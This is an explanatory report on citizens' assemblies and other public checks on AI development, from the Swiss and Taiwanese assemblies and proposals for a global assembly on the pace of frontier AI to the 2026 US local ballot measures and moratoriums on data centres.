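A sponsor, usually a government or parliament, first writes the question for the assembly. The wording affects what members debate. If they are asked how their country should use AI, they are unlikely to discuss whether a company should train a larger model. The organisers then invite people at random and draw the members from those who volunteer. Experts and interest groups give evidence, ideally including some whom the members have asked to hear. Facilitators run small-group discussions and stop confident speakers from taking over. The members draft recommendations and vote on them, and some assemblies require more than a simple majority. The sponsor then responds to the recommendations if it has promised to do so.

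The organisers draw members at random from those who volunteer, but some kinds of people volunteer more than others. Suppose they invite all 1,000 adults in a town to apply for 20 seats, and 10 per cent of the graduates volunteer but only 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Adults | Volunteers | Seats in a simple draw, on average | Seats in a stratified draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 400 | 40 | 11.4 | 8 |
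| Without a degree | 600 | 30 | 8.6 | 12 |

Suppose 40 graduates and 30 people without degrees volunteer for a 20-seat assembly in a town where 40 per cent of people are graduates. A simple draw would give graduates a majority of the seats. In a stratified draw, the organisers match the town by filling 8 seats from the graduates and 12 from the rest. A volunteer without a degree then has twice the chance of a seat (12 in 30, against 8 in 40).

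Stratifying corrects only for traits that the organisers measure. Suppose half the people in each group worry about AI, and worried people are three times as likely to volunteer. Three quarters of the volunteers in each group will then be worried, so a stratified draw for 20 seats will select about 15 worried people, when a true cross-section would have 10. The organisers could ask about worry on the invitation and stratify by that too, but they cannot ask about everything. Each added trait also multiplies the number of combinations to fill. Three age groups, two sexes, three levels of education and three political leanings make 54 combinations, more than the number of seats in most small assemblies.

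### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center, part of a federal technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI in November 2025 with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people whose addresses the national statistics office had drawn at random. Of these, 734 answered a survey about AI, and 177 of those respondents (about one in 40 of the people invited) said they were interested and free for all four days. The organisers blame the low response partly on short deadlines and partly on the technical subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew too little.

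A weighted draw selected 40 members. Each volunteer's chance of selection was adjusted so that the whole group would come close to the targets for age, sex, education and politics, rather than fill every combination of these traits.

| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
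| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The draw corrected the volunteers' surplus of graduates and part of their shortage of right-wing people, though 8.1 per cent of an assembly this size is only three people. The organisers did not list attitudes to AI among their selection criteria, although the survey had asked about them, so the members may have been unusually worried or enthusiastic about AI before they arrived.

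The members met over two weekends. On the first day they agreed rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and talked to two members of the national parliament. After more hearings on the second day, they grouped their concerns into eight clusters. They reduced these to five issues on the third day, and on the fourth they drafted proposals, debated them together and settled some choices by vote. Staff edited the text on a large screen in front of everyone.

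The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals in the result, some addressed to politicians and some to society at large. The members wanted a federal office for AI, lasting public funding for research, and an independent body to audit whether AI is used ethically. They proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and changes to unemployment insurance to help people move to new careers. They also asked for a label that certifies human-made work, stronger copyright, a task force on cybercrime, public education about AI, and more money for sports clubs and the arts so that people keep meeting in person.

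None of the proposals concerns how fast companies train new models, although the members said in their preamble that AI may be developing too rapidly for politics to keep up. They also called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions alone. They had only four days to cover topics from copyright to cybercrime, and the broad question led them towards matters that Swiss institutions could handle.

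EPFL's role as organiser may have influenced the members. It hosted the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied a main speaker, and the members then named it among the institutions whose AI research should get public money. On average, they also left with a more favourable view of AI. The 39 members who completed an exit survey rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This suggests that they did not feel pushed, but they would have struggled to notice if relevant arguments had been left out. Their support for EPFL may also reflect existing public trust, since 57 per cent of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

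No authority had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to respond to it. The final report, published in February 2026, contains no official response. The organisers planned to publicise the proposals and explore how they might feed into later debates. The assembly had equipped its members to judge the issues, but it had had no wider effect when the report was published.

### Assemblies that governments acted on

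An assembly in Taiwan had a sponsor with the power to act. In 2024 scammers were impersonating Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in AI-generated advertisements. Tang, then the digital minister, describes how text messages asking what should be done went out to 200,000 random phone numbers. Thousands of people volunteered, and organisers chose 447 of them by lot to match the country's demographics. They deliberated in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their ideas the same day. Eighty-five per cent of the members agreed on measures such as making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes and slowing down services that refused to comply. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties.

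Tang reports that impersonation advertisements on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94 per cent by 2025. This is a minister's own account and needs independent confirmation, and the police and the platforms may also have contributed to the fall. Still, the link between the assembly and the law is much clearer than in most consultations. The members considered a narrow question about companies that Taiwan could regulate, and almost nobody supported the scams. A global assembly on the pace of AI would have none of these advantages.

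Ireland has linked assemblies to referendums. In 2017, 64 per cent of the members of its Citizens' Assembly voted to allow abortion for any reason. Parliament then put the constitutional ban to a referendum, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal it.

A committee of the Irish parliament has also called for a citizens' assembly on AI, but it cannot set one up. That takes a government proposal and resolutions in both houses of parliament, which also set the assembly's question. Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and an assembly there could usefully consider how the country supervises them, though not how they train models in the United States.

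### A global assembly as a witness

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argued in 2023 for a global and deliberative approach to governing AI (Landemore, 2023), and she, Tang and Andrew Sorota called for a global assembly. Patel and Wilson (2025) made a similar case in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* and noted that a global assembly was already being set up, with climate change as its first subject.

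The idea became more specific after Dario Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that even willing companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because they are in two nested races. In the inner race, each developer fears that its rivals will overtake it. In the outer race, the US and Chinese governments each fear that restraint will give the other a strategic advantage. The races are connected because American companies and officials argue against binding rules mainly by saying that China would win. Landemore and Tang expect that argument to lose its force if the outer race ends.

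They compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to make safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country could gain by racing on.

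If this comparison is right, ending the two races doesn't require a world government, because each side needs only assurance that the others are cooperating. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could do some of the verifying. But developers bring in these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both developers and governments.

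Landemore had sketched how to build up to such an assembly a month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Since a full process would take years, she would begin with a consultation through chatbots, which already reach around a billion people, to produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions with each other. The last stage would be local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

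Landemore admits that the first stage has serious weaknesses. Chatbot users are not a cross-section of humanity, and the companies under discussion would control the software that summarises what people want. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, so a summary could lose much of the disagreement. She replies that many respected constitutions began with worse exclusions, such as excluding women, which later generations corrected. But those corrections took a century or more in some countries, and she wants a fast process because there may be only a few years to act.

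### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

Landemore and Tang's argument depends on which game the players are playing. In the table below, each of two governments can either pace its AI development or race. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for one of the governments under two views of the situation.

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 | 4 |
| This government races, the other paces | 3 | 5 |
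| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This government paces, the other races | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in what a government gains by racing alone. In the stag hunt, a government that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both paced.

Even in the stag hunt, pacing requires considerable trust. If a government thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pacing is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. A believable witness who raised a government's confidence from 50 to 80 per cent would therefore change its better choice from racing to pacing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the witness would make no difference to a one-off decision, because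 racing is worth more even if the government is certain its rival will pace.

The dilemma is less hopeless when it is repeated. If the governments check on each other every few months, each can punish cheating by racing from then on. A government that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while it would get 4 in every round if both kept pacing, so a government that cares about the future should keep pacing. Again, this requires reliable checks, and the threat works only if a lead of a few months is not enough to win for good.

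Whether the race is a stag hunt depends mainly on what people believe a lead is worth. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects to lose control of very capable AI would agree with them. A government that thinks the danger is small and the military advantage large would be in a prisoner's dilemma, or might not want a shared slowdown at all.

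The reactions to Amodei's essay suggest that neither government saw a joint slowdown as the best outcome. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. A White House adviser told the companies they were free to slow down by themselves. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. These public statements are partly bargaining, so they are weak evidence of what either government privately believes. But if either government prefers to race whatever the other does, the other does best by racing too. In that case, better evidence of danger might do more to bring about a slowdown than a better witness.

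Amodei's own position is more cautious than the parable. According to Eunews, he argues that developers in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without trusting anyone, by giving up some of its lead. Rousseau's hunters don't have this option because they all start from the same place.

The inner race is also harder to slow because it has more players. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each 90 per cent likely to hold back, and one defector is enough to spoil the slowdown. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). With the payoffs above, the developer should race even though it highly trusts each rival. A law covering every American developer would solve this more directly than an assembly could. Amodei considers such regulation the most effective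 route.

### Why Washington or Beijing would comply

A citizens' assembly of two hundred people chosen by lot would need engineers to inspect data centres and measure how many chips are running and for what purpose. Some progress comes from better software, which leaves little outward trace for inspectors to find. The assembly could choose the inspectors, question them and publish its judgement, but each government would then have to trust both the inspectors and the assembly. Nuclear inspectors work without an assembly, and their credibility comes from treaty rights, technical skill and seals on equipment.

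Selecting the members would be a political problem. If an assembly of 1,000 matched the world's population, about 170 members would be Chinese and about 40 American. The US government might reasonably wonder whether the Chinese members could speak freely, since they would have to return to China, and the Chinese government might wonder who had paid for the process and chosen the experts. The organisers would also need the Chinese government's permission to recruit in China, which would make full independence from governments difficult.

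Landemore does not expect a global constitution for AI to be enforceable in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners and states have invoked for decades. She would also penalise those who refuse to take part, for example by excluding them from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for buying chips and computing power. Using the table's numbers, a penalty of 2 would lower the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

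Somebody would have to impose that penalty. The United States leads in designing AI chips, and China already faces American restrictions on buying them, so the threat would put little extra pressure on either country. Europe has some leverage through ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips, but using it against the United States would be a large risk. Reputational pressure also works slowly. The Declaration's influence grew over decades, while developers replace their leading models within months.

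A global assembly could still affect both governments indirectly. It could give voters, legislators and smaller countries a specific demand to support, and a government that already wanted a slowdown could cite that demand as justification. Landemore and Tang note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown, and these employees might use such a demand. But governments can resist political pressure more easily than the word "set" in Landemore and Tang's title implies.

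### Frazier's council and federal contracts

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, proposes a body with more power over companies. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would choose the constitutions that AI models must follow if their developers want federal contracts. A constitution here is a document of values and instructions that a developer trains its model to follow.

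The members would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by developers, research groups, universities, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models behave under each constitution. It could also ask the council to make changes if AI abilities advanced beyond what the text covered. A developer could ignore all three constitutions and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects large companies and other customers to start preferring models that meet the federal standard.

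This design has a practical advantage over the global assembly, because the government doesn't need a treaty or any power over foreign companies to refuse to buy a product. Its effect depends on which three constitutions are on the menu, though. If OpenAI's own were one of them, OpenAI would not have to change anything. The council would also rely on a federal agency for its evidence and much of its training, and Rose observes that Americans currently have little confidence in the federal government.

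The council would influence how a model behaves but not how fast AI is developed. A developer could train as fast as it liked, and use a model internally under a different constitution, as long as the version it sold to the government complied. The government could attach other conditions to the same contracts, such as a promise to stop a training run when test results reach a given threshold, and an assembly could help decide how much risk the threshold should allow. Developers would then have to weigh federal contracts against the risk of falling behind competitors, and many might give up the contracts.

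### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring ordinary people into international talks. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat. The campaigners want local community assemblies and global deliberation to feed into forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. In their white paper, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, they argue that AI and its governance will lack legitimacy without such engagement.

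They published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue at the end of July. In September they were still designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington. Many small meetings cost less than one global assembly and can reach people who would never travel to one. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed even cheaper options, such as paying an existing climate assembly to consider AI's effects on the environment. But somebody has to combine the results, and whoever writes the summary can decide which disagreements to include.

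| Proposal | Who takes part | What they would do | Why others might comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global assembly | People from around the world, chosen by lot | Agree principles and witness whether rivals keep to a slower pace | Reputation, and perhaps access to chips and research |
| Frazier's council | 100 Americans, chosen by lot | Choose three constitutions for AI models | Federal contracts |
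| Citizens' Track | Community assemblies and global deliberation | Advise governments at UN talks | Governments' willingness to listen |

The UN has no power to set the pace of AI. It held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, but did not intend to negotiate formal rules there, according to Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. In September, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly, up from about 50 the year before. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres used the summit to ask governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight". Governments could use the framework to give citizens a formal part in that oversight.

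### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at almost all mental tasks. They would lift the ban only once there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not define buy-in, specify which public must give it, or suggest how to measure it.

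Polls would be the quickest measure, but Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that they only broadly indicate how people judge different proposals. Support for a pause already depends heavily on the wording of the question. How undecided people are counted matters even more here, because the ban would stay in place until the public approved lifting it. If buy-in meant the support of 60 per cent of all adults, and 32 per cent were undecided about superintelligence, roughly as many as in the Reuters/Ipsos poll on slowing AI down, then 88 per cent of those with an opinion would have to be in favour.

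A referendum would give a definite answer and let everyone vote. However, neither the United States nor China holds national referendums, and a vote in one country could not give consent for people elsewhere. A proposal could also pass without the support of most eligible voters. If half of them vote and 60 per cent of those approve, only 30 per cent of eligible voters have said yes. A fair question would have to specify the system and its safeguards, or a developer could treat one vote as permission for everything it built later.

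An assembly would produce the best-informed answer but the weakest evidence of what the whole public thinks. Even a random group of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a vote of 24 to 16 could easily come from an evenly divided population. With 1,000 members the margin falls to about 3 points, but by the time they voted, the members would have heard evidence that the rest of the public had not. "Buy-in" most naturally means that the public accepts something, so an assembly could not supply it alone. It could work out the safeguards and the wording, and leave the decision to a referendum or an elected legislature. Later polls could show whether support lasted.

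### Why people outside an assembly should accept its conclusions

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises this difficulty for assemblies in general in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Members are supposed to change their minds as they learn, but if they do, they stop resembling the public they were chosen to mirror. The Swiss members, for example, became more favourable to AI over four days, while their neighbours did not. A person outside the assembly has heard none of the arguments, did not choose the members and cannot remove them. Lafont concludes that asking that person to accept the result means asking for blind deference.

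James Fishkin, who developed a form of assembly called the deliberative poll, would reply that the members show what the public would think if it had the time and information. This gives outsiders some reason to take notice. But although 85 per cent of the Taiwanese members agreed on the measures against deepfakes, no outsider can know whether he or she would have agreed after deliberating. This may not matter much for a technical rule about advertisements, but it matters more for a decision about whether to accept a risk of catastrophe, where people differ in their values as well as their knowledge.

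Mark Warren and John Gastil suggested in 2015 that people can use an assembly as a trusted source of information, as they might a well-informed friend with nothing to gain. Oregon has tried this by having a small panel of citizens study a ballot measure and sending its findings to every voter. Voters are free to ignore them. Lafont accepts uses like this, in which an assembly prompts public debate or warns people that policy has drifted from what they would support on reflection, but she objects to letting an assembly make the decision.

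Landemore's book *Open Democracy* (2020) gives a different reply. Most citizens do not follow parliamentary debates either, yet they are expected to obey the laws parliament passes, and a lottery at least gives everyone an equal chance of serving. The comparison is a fair criticism of parliaments, but voters can remove a government they dislike, and they have no such power over the members of an assembly, who return to private life when it ends.

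Ireland's referendums are the best answer to Lafont's objection, because the public keeps the final decision. Voters agreed with the assembly on abortion. In March 2024 they rejected two constitutional amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, the one on family by about 68 per cent and the one on care by about 74 per cent. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so voters were not simply overruling its members, but they had the power to do so.

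No such vote is available for the whole world, so Lafont's objection applies most strongly to a global assembly that decides how fast AI should develop. It applies less to an assembly that questions inspectors in public and reports whether a promise was kept, because outsiders can check its reasons against the evidence. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could also set limits, before a crisis, on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. An elected legislature could make those limits law, and voters could then hold it responsible for them.

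## Local approval of data centres and their power supply

A citizens' assembly can usually only advise, but an American county board can stop a data centre by refusing to rezone the land. Local officials and voters often used such powers in 2026.

### The approvals a data centre needs

A large data centre in the United States needs permission from several bodies, and the public has a different role with each.

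| Approval | Who decides | Where the public comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | A hearing before the vote and, in some places, a referendum |
| Tax incentives | Local councils and state governments | Council meetings and, in a few places, a referendum |
| Air and water permits | Mostly state environmental agencies | Written comments, sometimes a hearing |
| Grid connection | The electricity company and the grid operator | Usually nowhere, unless the project needs a new power line or plant |
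| Electricity tariffs | State utility commissions, for most private power companies | Comments, or a formal part in the case |

Zoning rules limit what owners may build on their land. In December 2026 the supervisors of Stafford County, Virginia, turned down a data centre near Potomac Creek, their first refusal since they began approving data centres in 2023. The developer had applied for a change to the county's long-term plan, a rezoning from agriculture to heavy industry, and a permit for a substation. *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the supervisors refused all three because the site lay outside the areas meant for such development and they feared damage to wetlands and a historic cemetery.

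None of those reasons concerned AI. Officials have wide discretion over a rezoning, but they can usually refuse a permit only on land-use grounds such as noise, traffic or pollution. A council that refused a permit because it feared what an AI model might do would probably lose in court. If the land is already zoned for industry, the developer may not need a vote.

State agencies issue most of the permits for backup generators and gas turbines, which pollute the air, and for large discharges of water. People can usually comment on a permit for a major source of pollution, but the agency will normally grant it if the project meets the legal limits. A dispute over the turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, went to court.

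The public has the least say over the grid connection, which the developer and the electricity company mostly work out in private. Utility commissions influence who pays for it by approving tariffs. In July 2025 Ohio's commission told the power company AEP Ohio to charge new data centres above 25 megawatts for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Within months, developers' requests to the company had fallen from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Many of those requests were probably speculative, but the ruling, which few voters had heard of, still removed more planned demand than any single local referendum could.

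### Confidentiality agreements

Local officials often learn about a project long before residents do, because the developer asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Blake Hankey, the mayor of Harwood, North Dakota, signed one with Applied Digital, which is building a $3 billion AI data centre there. Construction began 21 days after the announcement. Hankey does not regret signing. He told Business Insider that nearby Fargo would almost certainly have won the project otherwise, and that Harwood would have received no tax revenue from it, according to Digi24's Romanian report on the interview, *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*.

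Companies have an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy only until they control the land, because landowners raise their prices when they hear that a rich buyer is interested. A state could make these confidentiality agreements lapse when the developer applies for permission, and require several months between the application and the vote. A statewide rule would cover Fargo too, which would address an objection Hankey could raise, that a town which insists on openness will lose projects to its neighbours.

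### When a national government can overrule a council

An American developer that is refused planning permission can sue, redesign the project or choose another site, but it generally cannot ask the federal government to grant permission. A developer in England can appeal to the national government, and the minister responsible for planning can take over the decision. In 2024, Three Rivers District Council refused a data centre on protected green-belt land at Abbots Langley, north-west of London. Angela Rayner, then the deputy prime minister, took over the appeal and approved the project in May 2025.

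The argument for letting a minister overrule a local refusal is that a data centre may benefit the whole country while its noise and traffic affect one village. But this power means the village's refusal is no longer binding, and a minister who has promised to attract AI investment is not a neutral judge of the national interest.

American councils could also lose their authority over data centres, since it comes from their states and Congress could try to restrict it. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who was lobbying for a data centre in Chandler, Arizona, told the city's planning commission in October 2025 that federal pre-emption was coming and that Chandler should settle its own terms first. The commission recommended approval by 5 votes to 1. The city council then unanimously refused the project, to cheers from the audience, according to Fox Business' *Arizona city unanimously rejects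 AI data center after residents' outcry*.

### Port Washington's referendum

In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 (66 per cent) to place a new limit on their council. Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide* (2026) described the measure too broadly, as requiring voter approval for future data centres.

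The measure applies to tax incremental districts, in which a city pays for the roads and pipes a project needs and recovers the money from the extra property tax the project brings in. The council must now get voters' approval before creating a district with a starting value of $10 million or more, or with project costs above $10 million, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. The requirement also covers districts created for other projects, such as factories, but not data centres that pay for their own roads and pipes.

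The referendum also does not stop the project that provoked it, though it could affect later proposals. Vantage Data Centers plans a $15 billion campus in Port Washington for OpenAI and Oracle, with an estimated demand of 3.5 gigawatts, and it reached its agreement with the city in August 2025, before the vote. Michael Beaster, of the group that proposed the measure, said there had not been enough public input on the Vantage project and that future projects would be stronger if residents believed in them.

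### The votes of 3 November

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on midterm election day, and favoured limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, sorts the measures by what each would do. The 40 are regrouped below by outcome.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
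| Banned large data centres, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 |
| Brought unzoned land under zoning rules | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Refused a rezoning, a new permitted use or negotiating terms | 6 |
| Gave non-binding advice against data centres | 9 |

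So 17 of the 40 were bans, in five states. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), is wrong, as is Mother Jones's report that voters everywhere but Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In Illinois, for instance, all the votes were advisory. Nearly 80 per cent of voters in the city of Joliet rejected data centres for AI (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*), but the city council may still approve one.

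Voters in Harwood, the exception, rejected a measure by about 325 to 105, but this was not exactly a vote for data centres either. The measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large new projects of any kind, and would not have affected the data centre already under construction. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for it, blamed the town's description of it on the ballot, saying "even I would've voted no". The mayor and the chamber of commerce had also campaigned against it, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*.

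Some news reports gave a total of 45 measures, 44 of which went against data centres, using a count by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Its *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes any measure whose question is about data centres and combines Ballotpedia's list with a second tracker, county records and local news, so it probably picked up a few measures that Ballotpedia missed or left out. The total also depends on the date of the count. On 21 September, Byrne's *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (2026) listed 38 measures for the whole year and none in Maine, New Jersey or North Dakota, all of which voted in November. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that voters had "approved" 44 restrictive measures, but on Bonatesta's count, 13 of the 40 results were rejections of measures that favoured data centres.

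### Which places got to vote

Of the 38 measures on Byrne's September list, citizens put 31 on the ballot by petition and local governments referred the other 7. The measures covered 30 counties, about 1 per cent of the national total, and more than half of the measures were in Ohio.

Getting a measure onto the ballot takes organisation and sometimes a lawsuit. In Ottawa, Kansas, residents collected enough signatures for a vote on banning data centres above 25 megawatts for ten years. The city commission took no action, so two residents sued, and in October a judge ordered the vote. O'Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that almost 72 per cent of voters approved the ban.

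Other campaigns failed before reaching a vote. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, submitted about 2,800 signatures when they needed about 5,000. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax breaks. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected a petition because it did not include legal descriptions of the land. In Ohio, a proposed statewide limit needed 413,487 signatures and did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

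The 40 results therefore come from places where people were already angry enough to organise, usually about a specific project. They are poor evidence of how a typical American town would vote, and the margins are probably larger than they would be elsewhere. The direction of the results is more believable, because national polls also find majorities against local data centres and all six of the local votes held earlier in 2026 went the same way. One of those votes produced California's first ban, in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) covered the early results.

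Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, were also due to decide on 1 December whether to authorise up to $55 billion in bonds for a data-centre campus, according to Ghost's advance report, *Arkansas voters face a $55 billion decision over a massive data center*. A company normally repays such bonds itself and benefits from cheaper borrowing or lower taxes. Mandan, North Dakota, set its vote on a 25-megawatt limit for 15 December.

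### The 25-megawatt cap

Most of the partial bans, especially in the Midwest, limit how much electricity a data centre can draw, usually to 25 megawatts, which is roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, about 38 times that limit. A town with this limit can still host many ordinary data centres, but not the kind where frontier developers train their largest models.

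Critics see no clear technical basis for the number, according to an article for developers in the National Law Review. They also say that it relies on outdated figures for the size of data centres, and that a facility's demand can be hard to measure. These complaints about precision are fair, but almost any limit between 25 and a few hundred megawatts would separate a local data centre from a campus like Colossus 2.

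Organisers in Mandan had a legal reason for choosing a 25-megawatt limit. Susan Beehler, one of them, told Prairie Public that they had looked for petitions elsewhere that had survived without a big legal challenge (*Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use*, 2026). Copying a limit that has lasted in other towns is sensible for volunteers who cannot afford a lawsuit, and it helps explain why the same number recurs.

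Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ordinance, suggested spreading 25-megawatt data centres across several Kansas towns so that no one city carries the whole burden. That could work for cloud storage. Matching Colossus 2, however, would take about 38 towns, and training one model across so many sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

### Vested rights

A new limit often does not apply to the project that prompted it. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a developer that has made enough progress under the old rules may finish the project under them. States differ on how much progress is enough, but many require a valid permit and substantial spending in reliance on it. In Ohio, where most of the 2026 measures were, the state supreme court ruled in 1960 that owners who apply for a building permit are generally entitled to a decision under the zoning rules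 in force when they applied.

The doctrine protects people, including both homeowners and technology companies, from officials who change the rules after someone has spent money in good faith. But it also rewards developers for getting approvals before residents have heard of the project, so developers gain more from confidentiality agreements.

A dispute in Coweta County, Georgia, may show how far this protection goes. In April its commissioners voted 3 to 2 to rezone land for Project Sail, a $17 billion campus of nine buildings. Opponents then gathered 11,065 valid signatures, 94 more than the state constitution requires, and forced a referendum for 12 January 2027. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026) reports that the measure would repeal the rezoning and ban all other data centres in the county. A company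 behind the project objected to the petition, and its lawyer expects litigation. If voters repeal the rezoning, a court may have to decide whether the developers already had a right to build.

The Coweta ballot also combines two questions: whether to ban data centres outright and whether to undo the rezoning. Kristin Wade, who helped to collect signatures, told CBS News Atlanta (*Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*) that she would rather limit data centres to land already zoned for industry than ban them. She supports the measure anyway, because it is the only way to undo the rezoning.

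A town that limits or bans new data centres may increase the income of those already operating or approved there. The National Law Review article reports early market commentary that operating and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable, because they face less new competition and may earn higher rents.

### Charlotte's moratorium

A moratorium gives officials time to write new rules before they approve more projects. By July 2026 at least 100 American localities had adopted one for data centres, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day moratorium on 8 June. The city stopped accepting applications, but developers with earlier approvals could keep building.

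Under the plan, staff would spend 75 days studying the effects of data centres and other cities' rules, then another 75 days proposing changes to the city code, holding a public hearing and putting the changes to a council vote. The City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026) lists a survey in which residents could rank their concerns in the meantime, six meetings in September where they could ask questions, and seven meetings of a task force of council appointees and technical experts, which would prepare recommendations.

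The city did not finish in time. The council held a hearing on 12 October on whether to extend the moratorium, and two weeks later extended it to no later than 18 October 2027 (City of Charlotte, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The pause could last 497 days, more than three times the original period. Staff will use the extra time to consult more experts and hire a consultant to draft detailed requirements.

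Charlotte has done well on timing and information for projects that nobody has yet applied to build. It won't be clear whether the public's contributions had any effect until the council adopts rules and explains them. The delay is understandable, since a city must learn about noise, water and the grid, and the state makes some of the decisions. But developers could fairly complain if the council kept extending a temporary pause without producing a draft policy.

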